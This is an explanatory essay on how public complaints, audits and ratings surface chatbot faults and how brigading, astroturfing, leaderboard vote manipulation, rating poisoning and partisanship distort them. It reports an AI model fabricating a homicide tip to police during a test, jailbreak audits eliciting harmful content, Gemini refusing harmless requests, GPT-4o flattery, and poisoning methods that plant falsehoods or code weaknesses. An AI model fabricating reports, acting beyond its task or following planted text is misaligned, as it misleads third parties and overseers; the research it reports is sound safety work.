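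On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a police form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page did not include a description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

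*Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that the tip went into spam and never reached investigators. The police department confirmed the incident to Reuters, but it could have read the tip without learning that an AI had written it. Anthropic could link the tip to its model, but it disclosed the incident only 83 days later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

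These cases occurred in tests and internal use, so the public had even less opportunity to see them than it would with a released product. But customers' agents visit the same kinds of websites and fill in the same kinds of forms. If one of them sends a false report as a side effect of a task, its user may never look at the page, and the recipient may assume that a person sent it. Anthropic describes the effects of the known cases as minimal. Its count includes only the cases it has identified so far, and few outsiders can add to it.

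### A systematic test of four chatbots

Researchers can test for failures without waiting for a victim to notice and complain. In June 2026, three researchers at McGill University published *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), which reports the results of 420 attempts to obtain harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The attempts covered six of the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, the Canadian government's proposed online safety law, in both English and French. In each attempt, an automated attacker tried to lead the chatbot to the harmful content over several turns of conversation.

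The chatbots produced the harmful content in full in 145 of the 420 attempts, or 35 per cent, but the rate varied greatly between products. Gemini complied in 62 per cent of attempts through its API and 67 per cent through its public website. Claude Haiku complied in 2 per cent through the API, and Claude's public version also refused reliably. Meta AI, which the researchers could test only in its public version, complied in 5 per cent, because a filter blocked most requests before the model could answer.

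ChatGPT's results were 62 per cent through the API and 38 per cent through the app. The researchers could not tell whether the app's extra protections explained the difference, because the app mostly used a smaller model than the one they tested through the API.

French was not consistently worse than English, unlike Spanish in the election test. ChatGPT's API failed in 67 per cent of English attempts and 57 per cent of French ones, but with about 30 attempts in each language, chance could easily produce that gap. One version of Gemini failed in 77 per cent of English attempts and 47 per cent of French ones. A developer who assumed that languages other than English are always less safe would not have predicted these results.

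Most of these figures would not have come from complaints, because a person who asks for harmful content and gets it is satisfied. In 2 of 6 attempts, the public version of Gemini filled in a fictional record of a 14-year-old's self-harm with details that a real child could have used. A child who got such an answer would be unlikely to report it. Readers of a public forum cannot tell a safe chatbot from one whose failures nobody mentions. The audit recorded refusals as well as failures, so the researchers could calculate a failure rate and compare companies.

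Steel and colleagues argue that companies have an economic reason to correct a chatbot that refuses too much, because annoyed users complain or leave. A company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms a user, and often nobody else hears of the harm. If they are right, public complaints put more pressure on companies to loosen their safeguards than to tighten them. The Reddit results fit this account only loosely, since the large category of general frustration includes many matters besides refusals. Concern for reputation can also push companies to tighten safeguards, as it did when Grok's images of undressed women became a scandal.

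The audit also has gaps. It measures how chatbots respond to a determined attacker, not how often ordinary people meet harmful content. It covers only harms chosen in advance, and a list based on the Canadian bill would not have included the grief that Reddit users felt when a familiar model disappeared. The researchers also left out the bill's remaining category, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status. Outside observation had already found harm in this area that the audit could not, when Bouchaud's study of images that Grok was posting found sexualised pictures of girls.

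### Why dangerous capabilities need testing before release

The formula does not account for how serious a failure is. In the first example above, 2,000 conversations contain the fault for each public post. That is acceptable for discovering a wrong opening time, but not for discovering that a model gives real help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid, which is dangerous even if only one person uses it.

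Someone who discovers that a model can help develop weapons may want to use that ability, and so has good reason not to report it. An innocent user is unlikely to come across it, or to have the expertise to recognise that the instructions would work. This may be partly why weapons development did not appear in the Reddit categories, although experts consider it important enough to put on the MIT list. The lack of public complaints about it is no evidence that models are safe in this respect.

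Even a well-meant report can make matters worse. A screenshot of a chatbot flattering its user puts nobody in greater danger, but a post showing how to get weapons advice from a model gives the method to everyone who reads it before the company can respond. Users publish ways around chatbots' safeguards, and these posts can help developers close the gaps, but for a time they also help attackers.

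A fix after the event also helps less, because switching off a model does not remove instructions that somebody has already copied. If the developer has released the model for download, it may be impossible to switch off every copy.

For these reasons, experts have to test for such abilities under controlled conditions before the public has access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. These tests can miss things, and the false police tip shows that a test connected to the live internet can affect strangers, so developers also have to contain the tests.

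## Can organised groups distort the signal?

An organised group can distort the signal by brigading, which means coordinating to make a view or complaint look more common or better supported than it is. Suppose 40 people agree in a private chat to post that a chatbot insulted them, when it insulted only two of them. A developer who counts the posts will think the fault is 20 times as common as it is. Faults that users rarely notice cause the opposite error, because they draw too few complaints.

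### How to recognise brigading

Three other activities can look much the same to an outsider. In an open campaign, real users agree to press for something and say so, often under a shared hashtag. In commercial astroturfing, a company or its agency poses as ordinary customers. In automated posting, software publishes the posts. These can overlap, since a company posing as its own customers may also use bots. Four questions help tell them apart.

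| | Do the posters coordinate? | Do they disclose it? | Have they used the system? | Can others reproduce what they report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigading | Yes | No | Perhaps some of them | Sometimes |
| Open campaign | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Commercial astroturfing | Yes, for a company | No | Perhaps none of them | Seldom |
| Automated posting | One operator may run many accounts | Varies | The operator may have | Varies |

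Coordination alone is no reason for suspicion. The strangers who tested Twitter's image crop in 2020 built on each other's experiments, which improved their evidence. The clearest difference between a campaign and brigading is that a campaign discloses its coordination. A group that hides its coordination may still be reporting a real fault, so a developer should ignore the number of posts in a brigaded complaint but check whether the fault exists.

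In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, the company said it had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but that within 24 hours "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability". Tay began posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The people who complained were right that Tay had misbehaved, even though an organised group had provoked it.

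### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by popular vote. On LMArena, one of the best known, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then gives each chatbot a score that best explains all the votes. If chatbots A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then:

chance that A beats B = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If chatbot A's score is 0.2 higher than chatbot B's, A should win about 55 per cent of their contests. When many chatbots have scores this close together, a small change in one chatbot's score can move it past several rivals.

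*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand votes could move a model up or down the rankings on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then known, if the site had no defences. The researchers worked on an offline copy of the site. The real one already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and its developers were adding logins.

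In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several tactics on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Single tactics raised some models by up to 15 or 20 places. Combined tactics raised models by up to 45 places, although only nine models rose by more than ten. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

The researchers did not manipulate the live rankings. They found that the number of votes needed to shift a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a gain that took 2,000 votes in their data might take about 100,000 there. The site's smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the one they tested.

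Each defence has a drawback. One change to the scoring formula cut one tactic's largest gain from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased its average gain. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. This could flag an honest user who prefers that model and miss a group that spreads its votes over many accounts. Requiring a verified login makes it harder for one person to vote many times, but drives away people who don't want a company to know what they asked.

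Even without creating false complaints, a false ranking could make true ones easier to dismiss, because a developer can point to thousands of votes that seem to show users are happy.

### Ratings that developers use in training

A group could do more lasting damage through the thumbs-up button if a developer trains its model on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with two small open models. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings used for training were malicious.

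The effect depended heavily on the type of test used after the attack. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one up to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent before the attack. When it answered an open question instead, it mostly gave its original answer. Even after training on 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it repeated the falsehood in only 16 per cent of answers. Code was more vulnerable, and after the standard attack, 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open programming tasks contained the security weakness the attackers wanted.

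The attack worked even when ordinary ratings far outnumbered malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without any malicious ratings. If this holds for larger systems, millions of honest users are not enough protection. But Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial chatbots, whose developers may filter ratings before using them.

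A developer could limit how many ratings from each account enter the training data. An attacker would then need more accounts, but the limit would also reduce the influence of people who use the chatbot all day and are well placed to notice faults. It also wouldn't prevent errors caused by honest users, whose ratings may have caused GPT-4o's flattery. Developers need to test how ratings affect the model whether or not anyone means harm.

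### Ratings in Community Notes

On X's Community Notes, a group from one side gains little by adding more ratings, because a note needs support from both sides. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a group could fake agreement between the sides. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, and the others are at Stanford University.

Researchers ran simulations on real ratings up to January 2025, using only X's core scoring model. Up to 10.7 per cent of notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score could pass the threshold for display with fewer than ten extra ratings. No note that already scored low enough to count as unhelpful could pass with so few. The researchers estimated that promoting one note would cost about $30, most of it for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers. X's full system has further checks, which would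 make repeated attacks more expensive.

Most ways of making manipulation harder also burden honest people. Stricter identity checks exclude some legitimate contributors. Puzzles that block bots make rating slower for everyone. If notes need more ratings or a higher score to be displayed, fewer good ones appear, and they appear later. The system already displays only a small share of notes.

X chose a different defence. It now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it has asked contributors for, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. If X asked a random 1 per cent of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the cost of promoting one note would rise to about $3,000. Honest volunteers can still rate whatever they like, but a good note might be delayed or fail if the contributors X asks happen to be unusually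 hostile to it, or if too few of them reply.

Groups can also try to keep accurate notes hidden. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published software on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. A minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down every note they thought helpful, only unhelpful notes appeared.

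The 12 per cent of raters in the simulation would be about 70,000 people on X, where Chuai and colleagues counted more than 583,000 raters by July 2024. A group that concentrated on one subject might need far fewer. Chuai and colleagues also found that 30 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, but their data do not separate organised down-rating from ordinary disagreement, so it is unclear whether organised groups contributed.

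In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, bridging also kept more than 40 per cent of helpful notes from ever appearing under realistic conditions, even when every rater was honest. Requiring agreement across camps would probably block valid complaints about chatbots just as often. A complaint about a fault that affects only Spanish speakers, for example, might never win support from people who use the chatbot in English.

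### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The hardest case for these tests is a campaign by real users who coordinated in public and wanted something that might have been bad for them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The only exception was for business and education customers, who could use the model in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

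Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One person called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about their rights, though the analysis can show only that these themes were associated. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and Lai did not filter out automated ones, so bots may have written some of the posts.

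Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model classified the 57,419 that were clear enough. About 11 per cent of these dealt mainly with collective action, such as petitions and efforts to keep the issue visible, so users were coordinating openly. Roughly 40 per cent gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said no other model was an adequate replacement.

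These posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Counting only one post per account would cut the campaign's total by about 90 per cent and give a better idea of how many people took part. But it would also count only one report from someone who had reported ten different faults. A developer can avoid this by counting each account once per fault, but somebody then has to decide which posts describe the same fault.

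By the tests above, this was a campaign rather than brigading. The participants used a public hashtag, and many described their own use of the model in detail. Anyone could confirm that GPT-4o was gone, but it is harder to establish whether its successors were worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested and rejected the common claim that newer models had lost their empathy.

Safety concerns complicated the request. OpenAI had already withdrawn the extreme version of April 2025, but the version people were asking for was still known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" went further, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently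 aligned model" and hoping that it would die soon.

There was a good case for restoring the model in August. People had built their work around a product they were paying for, and they lost it with little or no warning. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement announcement that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred the model's warmth. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone. By that account, the company learned from the protest about needs it had overlooked when planning the launch.

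The case against giving in to the campaign is that people may have loved the model because it flattered them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a chatbot tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Someone harmed by flattery may not know it and may join the campaign. People who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to campaign, so the hashtag doesn't show how many of them there were.

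The campaign was therefore good evidence that removing GPT-4o abruptly hurt people, and restoring the model for a limited time was a reasonable response. But it was poor evidence about whether the model was safe. Judging that requires tests of how the model affects people over time, so its users' loyalty would not have justified keeping it permanently.

Volume doesn't explain OpenAI's two decisions either. Posting was heavier around the February retirement than in August, yet only the August protest succeeded. OpenAI said that by the February retirement just 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all users, it understates demand, because only paying subscribers could choose the model. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people, many times the number who posted under the hashtag.

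### Promotional posts on Reddit

Commercial astroturfing has become a problem on Reddit, where many complaints about chatbots appear. Companies often do it to influence the chatbots themselves, since some search the web and repeat what they find. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had flooded r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026, its volunteer moderators stopped accepting new posts on those subjects. The forum has about 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*, so the ban also affected many people with honest questions.

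One thread began with what looked like an ordinary request for help from a member worried about cholesterol, who later added a link to a dose-tracking app. The moderator told 404 Media that the app's makers had probably written the thread and had used bots for some of the comments. Readers could not have known this from the first post.

Other forums have had similar trouble. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that moderators of a business software forum banned promotional posts in June, and that those of a jewellery forum warned members about disguised marketing after a retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager". Reddit says its AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing 'slop' with its own AI*. That figure doesn't measure how much spam gets through.

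Very little text may be enough to influence an AI search tool's answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an experiment in which Cornell University researchers added promotional text to copies of Reddit comments, without posting anything on the real site. As few as 13 words often changed what the tools recommended. Tingwei Zhang, one of the researchers, said it was hard to tell such text from a real user's opinion. A moderator who deletes every recommendation for a restaurant to remove the planted ones will also delete honest ones.

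Reddit plans to ask accounts that appear automated to prove that a person runs them. Hal Triedman, another of the Cornell researchers, mentioned biometric checks as a possible stronger measure but did not recommend them. People who rely on anonymity to report a sensitive conversation may stop posting if they fear a check could expose them.

Marketers may now have less incentive to plant Reddit posts to influence ChatGPT's answers. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT was citing Reddit less often. But EMARKETER cites an analysis that ranks Reddit as the most-cited website in AI answers overall, so marketers still have reason to post there.

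The OECD lists the flooding as an AI incident in *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*. Software wrote the entry's summary and its reasons for the classification from news coverage, so the entry adds no independent evidence. Counting it alongside the original articles would count the same events twice.

### Could someone fake a complaint about a chatbot?

The same methods could spread false complaints about a rival's chatbot or praise for one's own. The reports on Reddit by 404 Media and EMARKETER cover health products, software and jewellery, and do not document AI companies doing either. The studies of the GPT-4o campaign do not document any brigaded complaints, but none of them set out to look for any, so this does not show that such complaints are rare. Rowe and colleagues, who conducted the largest study of Reddit complaints, warn that social media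 platforms increasingly contain AI-generated posts, and treat their data as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm.

One defence is to ask for proof of use, such as a conversation record that the company can match to its own logs. This would stop people who had never used the chatbot from reporting invented answers. It would also exclude many bystanders, such as women whose photographs Grok altered, and bereaved relatives who cannot open the user's conversations. People with sensitive conversations would have to hand them over or stay silent.

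A better defence is to give more weight to one reproducible case than to many similar posts. Fake accounts, however numerous, cannot make a fault appear when an engineer runs the test. This rule also protects small groups of honest users, because one clear example can count for more than many posts. Reproducible examples helped Anthropic trace the decline of Claude Code in 2026.

But some real faults fail this test because they are hard to reproduce. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 appeared only intermittently, and a harmful relationship that develops over months of conversation may be impossible to recreate. The test also favours programmers, who can supply logs and a short test case, over a frightened teenager with a single screenshot. Failure to reproduce a complaint should lower its priority only when the fault is one that ought to recur. For other faults, a company can search its own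 records for similar conversations, including those of people who never complained.

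## What does partisanship do to public complaints?

People who share a political outlook can distort the picture of a chatbot's faults without coordinating. Each of them looks for the faults their side worries about, so they make many similar complaints, all of them honest. Partisanship also affects how people judge an answer, so a reply that seems fair to one reader can seem slanted to another. And it influences which complaints get results, because company owners and government officials have political views too.

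Complaint counts can mislead even if everyone judges the answers correctly, because one side may check more answers than the other. Suppose a chatbot slants 5 per cent of its political answers to the left and 5 per cent to the right. If 900 conservatives and 100 liberals each ask one question, and complain only about an answer slanted against them, the conservatives will make about 45 complaints and the liberals about five. Anyone who just counts the complaints will wrongly conclude that the chatbot leans left.

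### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Within three weeks, users were angrily sharing images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Conservative critics did much to find and spread the examples. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

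In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) confirmed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, because its users come from all over the world. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group, and thanked users for their feedback.

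The critics' politics probably helped them find the problem. Someone who suspects a company of overdoing diversity will think to ask for a picture of a pope or a Viking, while someone making a birthday card has no reason to. Participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues searched in much the same way.

Critics who saw deliberate hostility to white people had a weaker case. Google's explanation that the fault was an accident accounts for the images of Black Nazi soldiers, which no advocate of diversity would have wanted. However, Google had an interest in presenting it that way, and outsiders could not inspect the tuning. Users had earlier criticised image software for the opposite fault, as when Portrait AI turned people of colour white, and Google overcorrected.

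These pictures got more attention than their potential harm warranted. They were offensive, but anyone could see that they were wrong, which wasn't true of the out-of-date voting deadlines that chatbots gave in 2026. Unlike a wrong deadline, a picture of a Black Viking makes a political point at a glance.

### Who flags whom on Community Notes

X publishes the data behind Community Notes, so researchers can measure partisanship there, while they could only guess at it from complaints about chatbots. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Community Notes during its pilot. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) reports that Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check tweets by Republicans as tweets by other Democrats, and that Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check tweets by Democrats as tweets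 by other Republicans.

The contributors' politics also affected their ratings. Democrats rated 83.1 per cent of fellow Democrats' notes helpful, but 43.3 per cent of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87.1 per cent of fellow Republicans' notes helpful, but 25.9 per cent of Democrats' notes.

A partisan motive doesn't make a correction wrong. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag on 86 per cent of them. Rand suggested that the two sides might police each other's content. The evidence for this is thin, since agreement from a single fact-checker is a lenient standard and the check did not cover misleading tweets that nobody had flagged.

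By 2023 the scheme was no longer a pilot, and the bridging algorithm determined which notes everyone saw. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They worked out each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
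|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that reached helpful status | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Number of helpful notes | 5,911 | 13,658 |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so a larger Republican presence on X does not explain the gap. Republicans may share more misleading material, or contributors may be quicker to flag Republicans' posts, for instance because more of the contributors are Democrats.

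Republicans' posts drew 60 per cent of proposed notes and 70 per cent of those rated helpful, a rating that requires agreement between raters from both sides. If partisan zeal had produced the extra flags, many should have failed that test, and the Republican share should have fallen. Renault and colleagues found that the odds of a note succeeding were still 63 per cent higher on a Republican's post after they allowed for the topic and for the poster's followers, verified status and number of posts. They conclude that bias among raters cannot explain the difference.

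That conclusion is a little too strong. The bridging algorithm can reject bad notes, but it can't make up for good notes that nobody wrote. Suppose each party's supporters publish 100 misleading posts, and contributors write sound notes on 60 of the Republican posts and 30 of the Democratic ones. The Republican posts will get twice as many helpful notes, even though both sides misled equally often. Ruling this out would require checking a random sample of posts instead of the ones contributors chose.

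The results make it unlikely that partisan flagging explains the whole gap, and they support a real difference in what people shared. The size of that difference is less certain, because when the researchers used only one of their two main ways of identifying a poster's party, the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on which one they used.

A chatbot company that hears mostly from one side faces the same uncertainty, usually with less information.

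### How partisans read the same answer

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested how much of the disagreement about political bias comes from the reader. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The 10,007 raters made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). They compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them, so their opinions of Google or Musk could not influence the ratings.

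On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was larger. People perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which had the least. Both Republicans and Democrats saw the models from Musk's xAI as the second most slanted.

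The two sides disagreed more about the amount of slant than about its direction. Democrats also saw a left-wing bias, so conservatives were not simply imagining it. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that Grok came out furthest left when the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted higher in quality. In the original study, telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased.

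An answer can seem slanted without being wrong. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer that favored abolition and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Readers judged it left-leaning. No fact settles that question, so it's reasonable to want both sides. But when evidence does settle a question, an accurate answer may look partisan to people who reject the evidence. Hall accepts that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh how slanted an answer seems.

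A chatbot that avoids offending anyone can fail to make even easy moral judgments. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person had to decide. Hall recalls that Google quickly fixed this answer, but a company that only wanted to reduce complaints of bias would have good reason to train its chatbot to give many more like it.

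People with different politics may get different answers to the same question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in their politics. Each user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT sided with whoever was asking, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, without adopting their view, and almost never with anyone else. Grok sided with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

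If a liberal and a conservative post contradictory screenshots, both may therefore be showing what the chatbot told them, even if a developer who asks the same question in a new chat gets neither answer.

### Musk's promises to change Grok

On X, users can complain about Grok directly to its owner, Elon Musk. In June 2025 one user called Grok too progressive because it had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that statement, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

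On 21 June, Musk asked people on X for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. In early July, xAI gave Grok the line about political incorrectness and also told it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased.

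Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users were now complaining from the other direction, accusing Grok of a tilt to the right. It had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Some of Grok's answers changed completely. The first example below comes from NPR Illinois (2025) and the other two from The Decoder.

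| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates, after Musk said he would "fix that by morning" |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Could not say without neutral statistics (16 May) | The left (after the prompt change of 6 July) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |

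Three striking answers could be chance or careful selection, so *The New York Times* tested Grok more systematically. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

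The shift was uneven. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after Grok's antisemitic posts moved its answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 15 July the company again allowed Grok to be politically incorrect.

The test also provided good evidence that the slant of Grok's public version came largely from a few sentences in the system prompt. A version sold to businesses, without those sentences, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The test can't show how much users' complaints contributed, because Musk already held many of the views that Grok came to express. But the complaints gave him particular answers to object to, and people could tell from his promises in reply which complaints were likely to work.

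Complaints from Musk's opponents sometimes succeeded. In February 2025, xAI withdrew a hidden instruction that protected him and Trump after users exposed it. But the company found that instruction hard to defend, whereas in the summer it was changing answers that Musk disliked.

Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about Western civilisation "by morning", whereas X took days to start restricting the chatbot's pictures of undressed women in January 2026. Rewriting a prompt is easier than restricting a popular feature, but Musk's companies still acted faster on an opinion he disliked than on a serious harm to strangers.

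Later tests suggest that Grok has become more favourable to conservatives, though not conservative on every issue. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with the newer Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes observers' concern that an earlier update had begun to promote fringe climate claims. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok also accommodated climate sceptics more often than the other systems did.

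*The Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than the others, but 40 per cent of its answers still contained only left-leaning arguments. On transgender rights it gave only conservative arguments, in line with Musk's public position. Users who complained that Grok was too far left got a chatbot with a different mix of left- and right-slanted answers.

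### From complaints to government demands

Officials can take up complaints too. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand an explanation after some chatbots put Trump last when a user asked them to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is a matter of judgement, so there was no correct answer to compare the chatbots' answers with.

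On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. Its second is a model that would not make pictures celebrating white people's achievements. The order names no company, but both examples match the complaints about Gemini that Google had acted on 17 months earlier.

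Raghavan had described tuning that failed to allow for exceptions. The order attributes the same kind of fault to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The explanations overlap, but the order treats the fault as a sign of an ideology that poses "an existential threat to reliable AI". A few memorable pictures became the main evidence for a rule that covers every language model the government buys.

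The rule requires models to be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks its contract and does not fix the breach may have to pay for removing its model. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy.

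A government can reasonably ask for neutrality in software that serves people of every party, and the Stanford study suggests that Democrats would also notice an improvement. But the order's only example of an ideological dogma is DEI, so an official who used that wording as a guide would have help finding only one side's faults.

In December, the director of the White House budget office set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Suppliers must give agencies basic documents about their models and a way to send feedback about biased answers, which can be a general inbox. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for their own staff to report such answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of a supplier's bias tests, its system prompts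 and details of any training done abroad.

The memo is milder than the order's title suggests. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, it does not bar agencies from buying any particular model. It exempts national security systems and does not bind agencies that use free, open-source models. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* set out how that department would apply the memo. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

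The memo requires federal agencies to give their employees a reporting channel, which ordinary users mostly lack. The channel is for untruthful or ideologically slanted answers, and the memo does not create one for a chatbot that flatters a suicidal person or makes fake nude images of a stranger. Those harms have less to do with the political argument that produced the order.

### The companies' own bias tests

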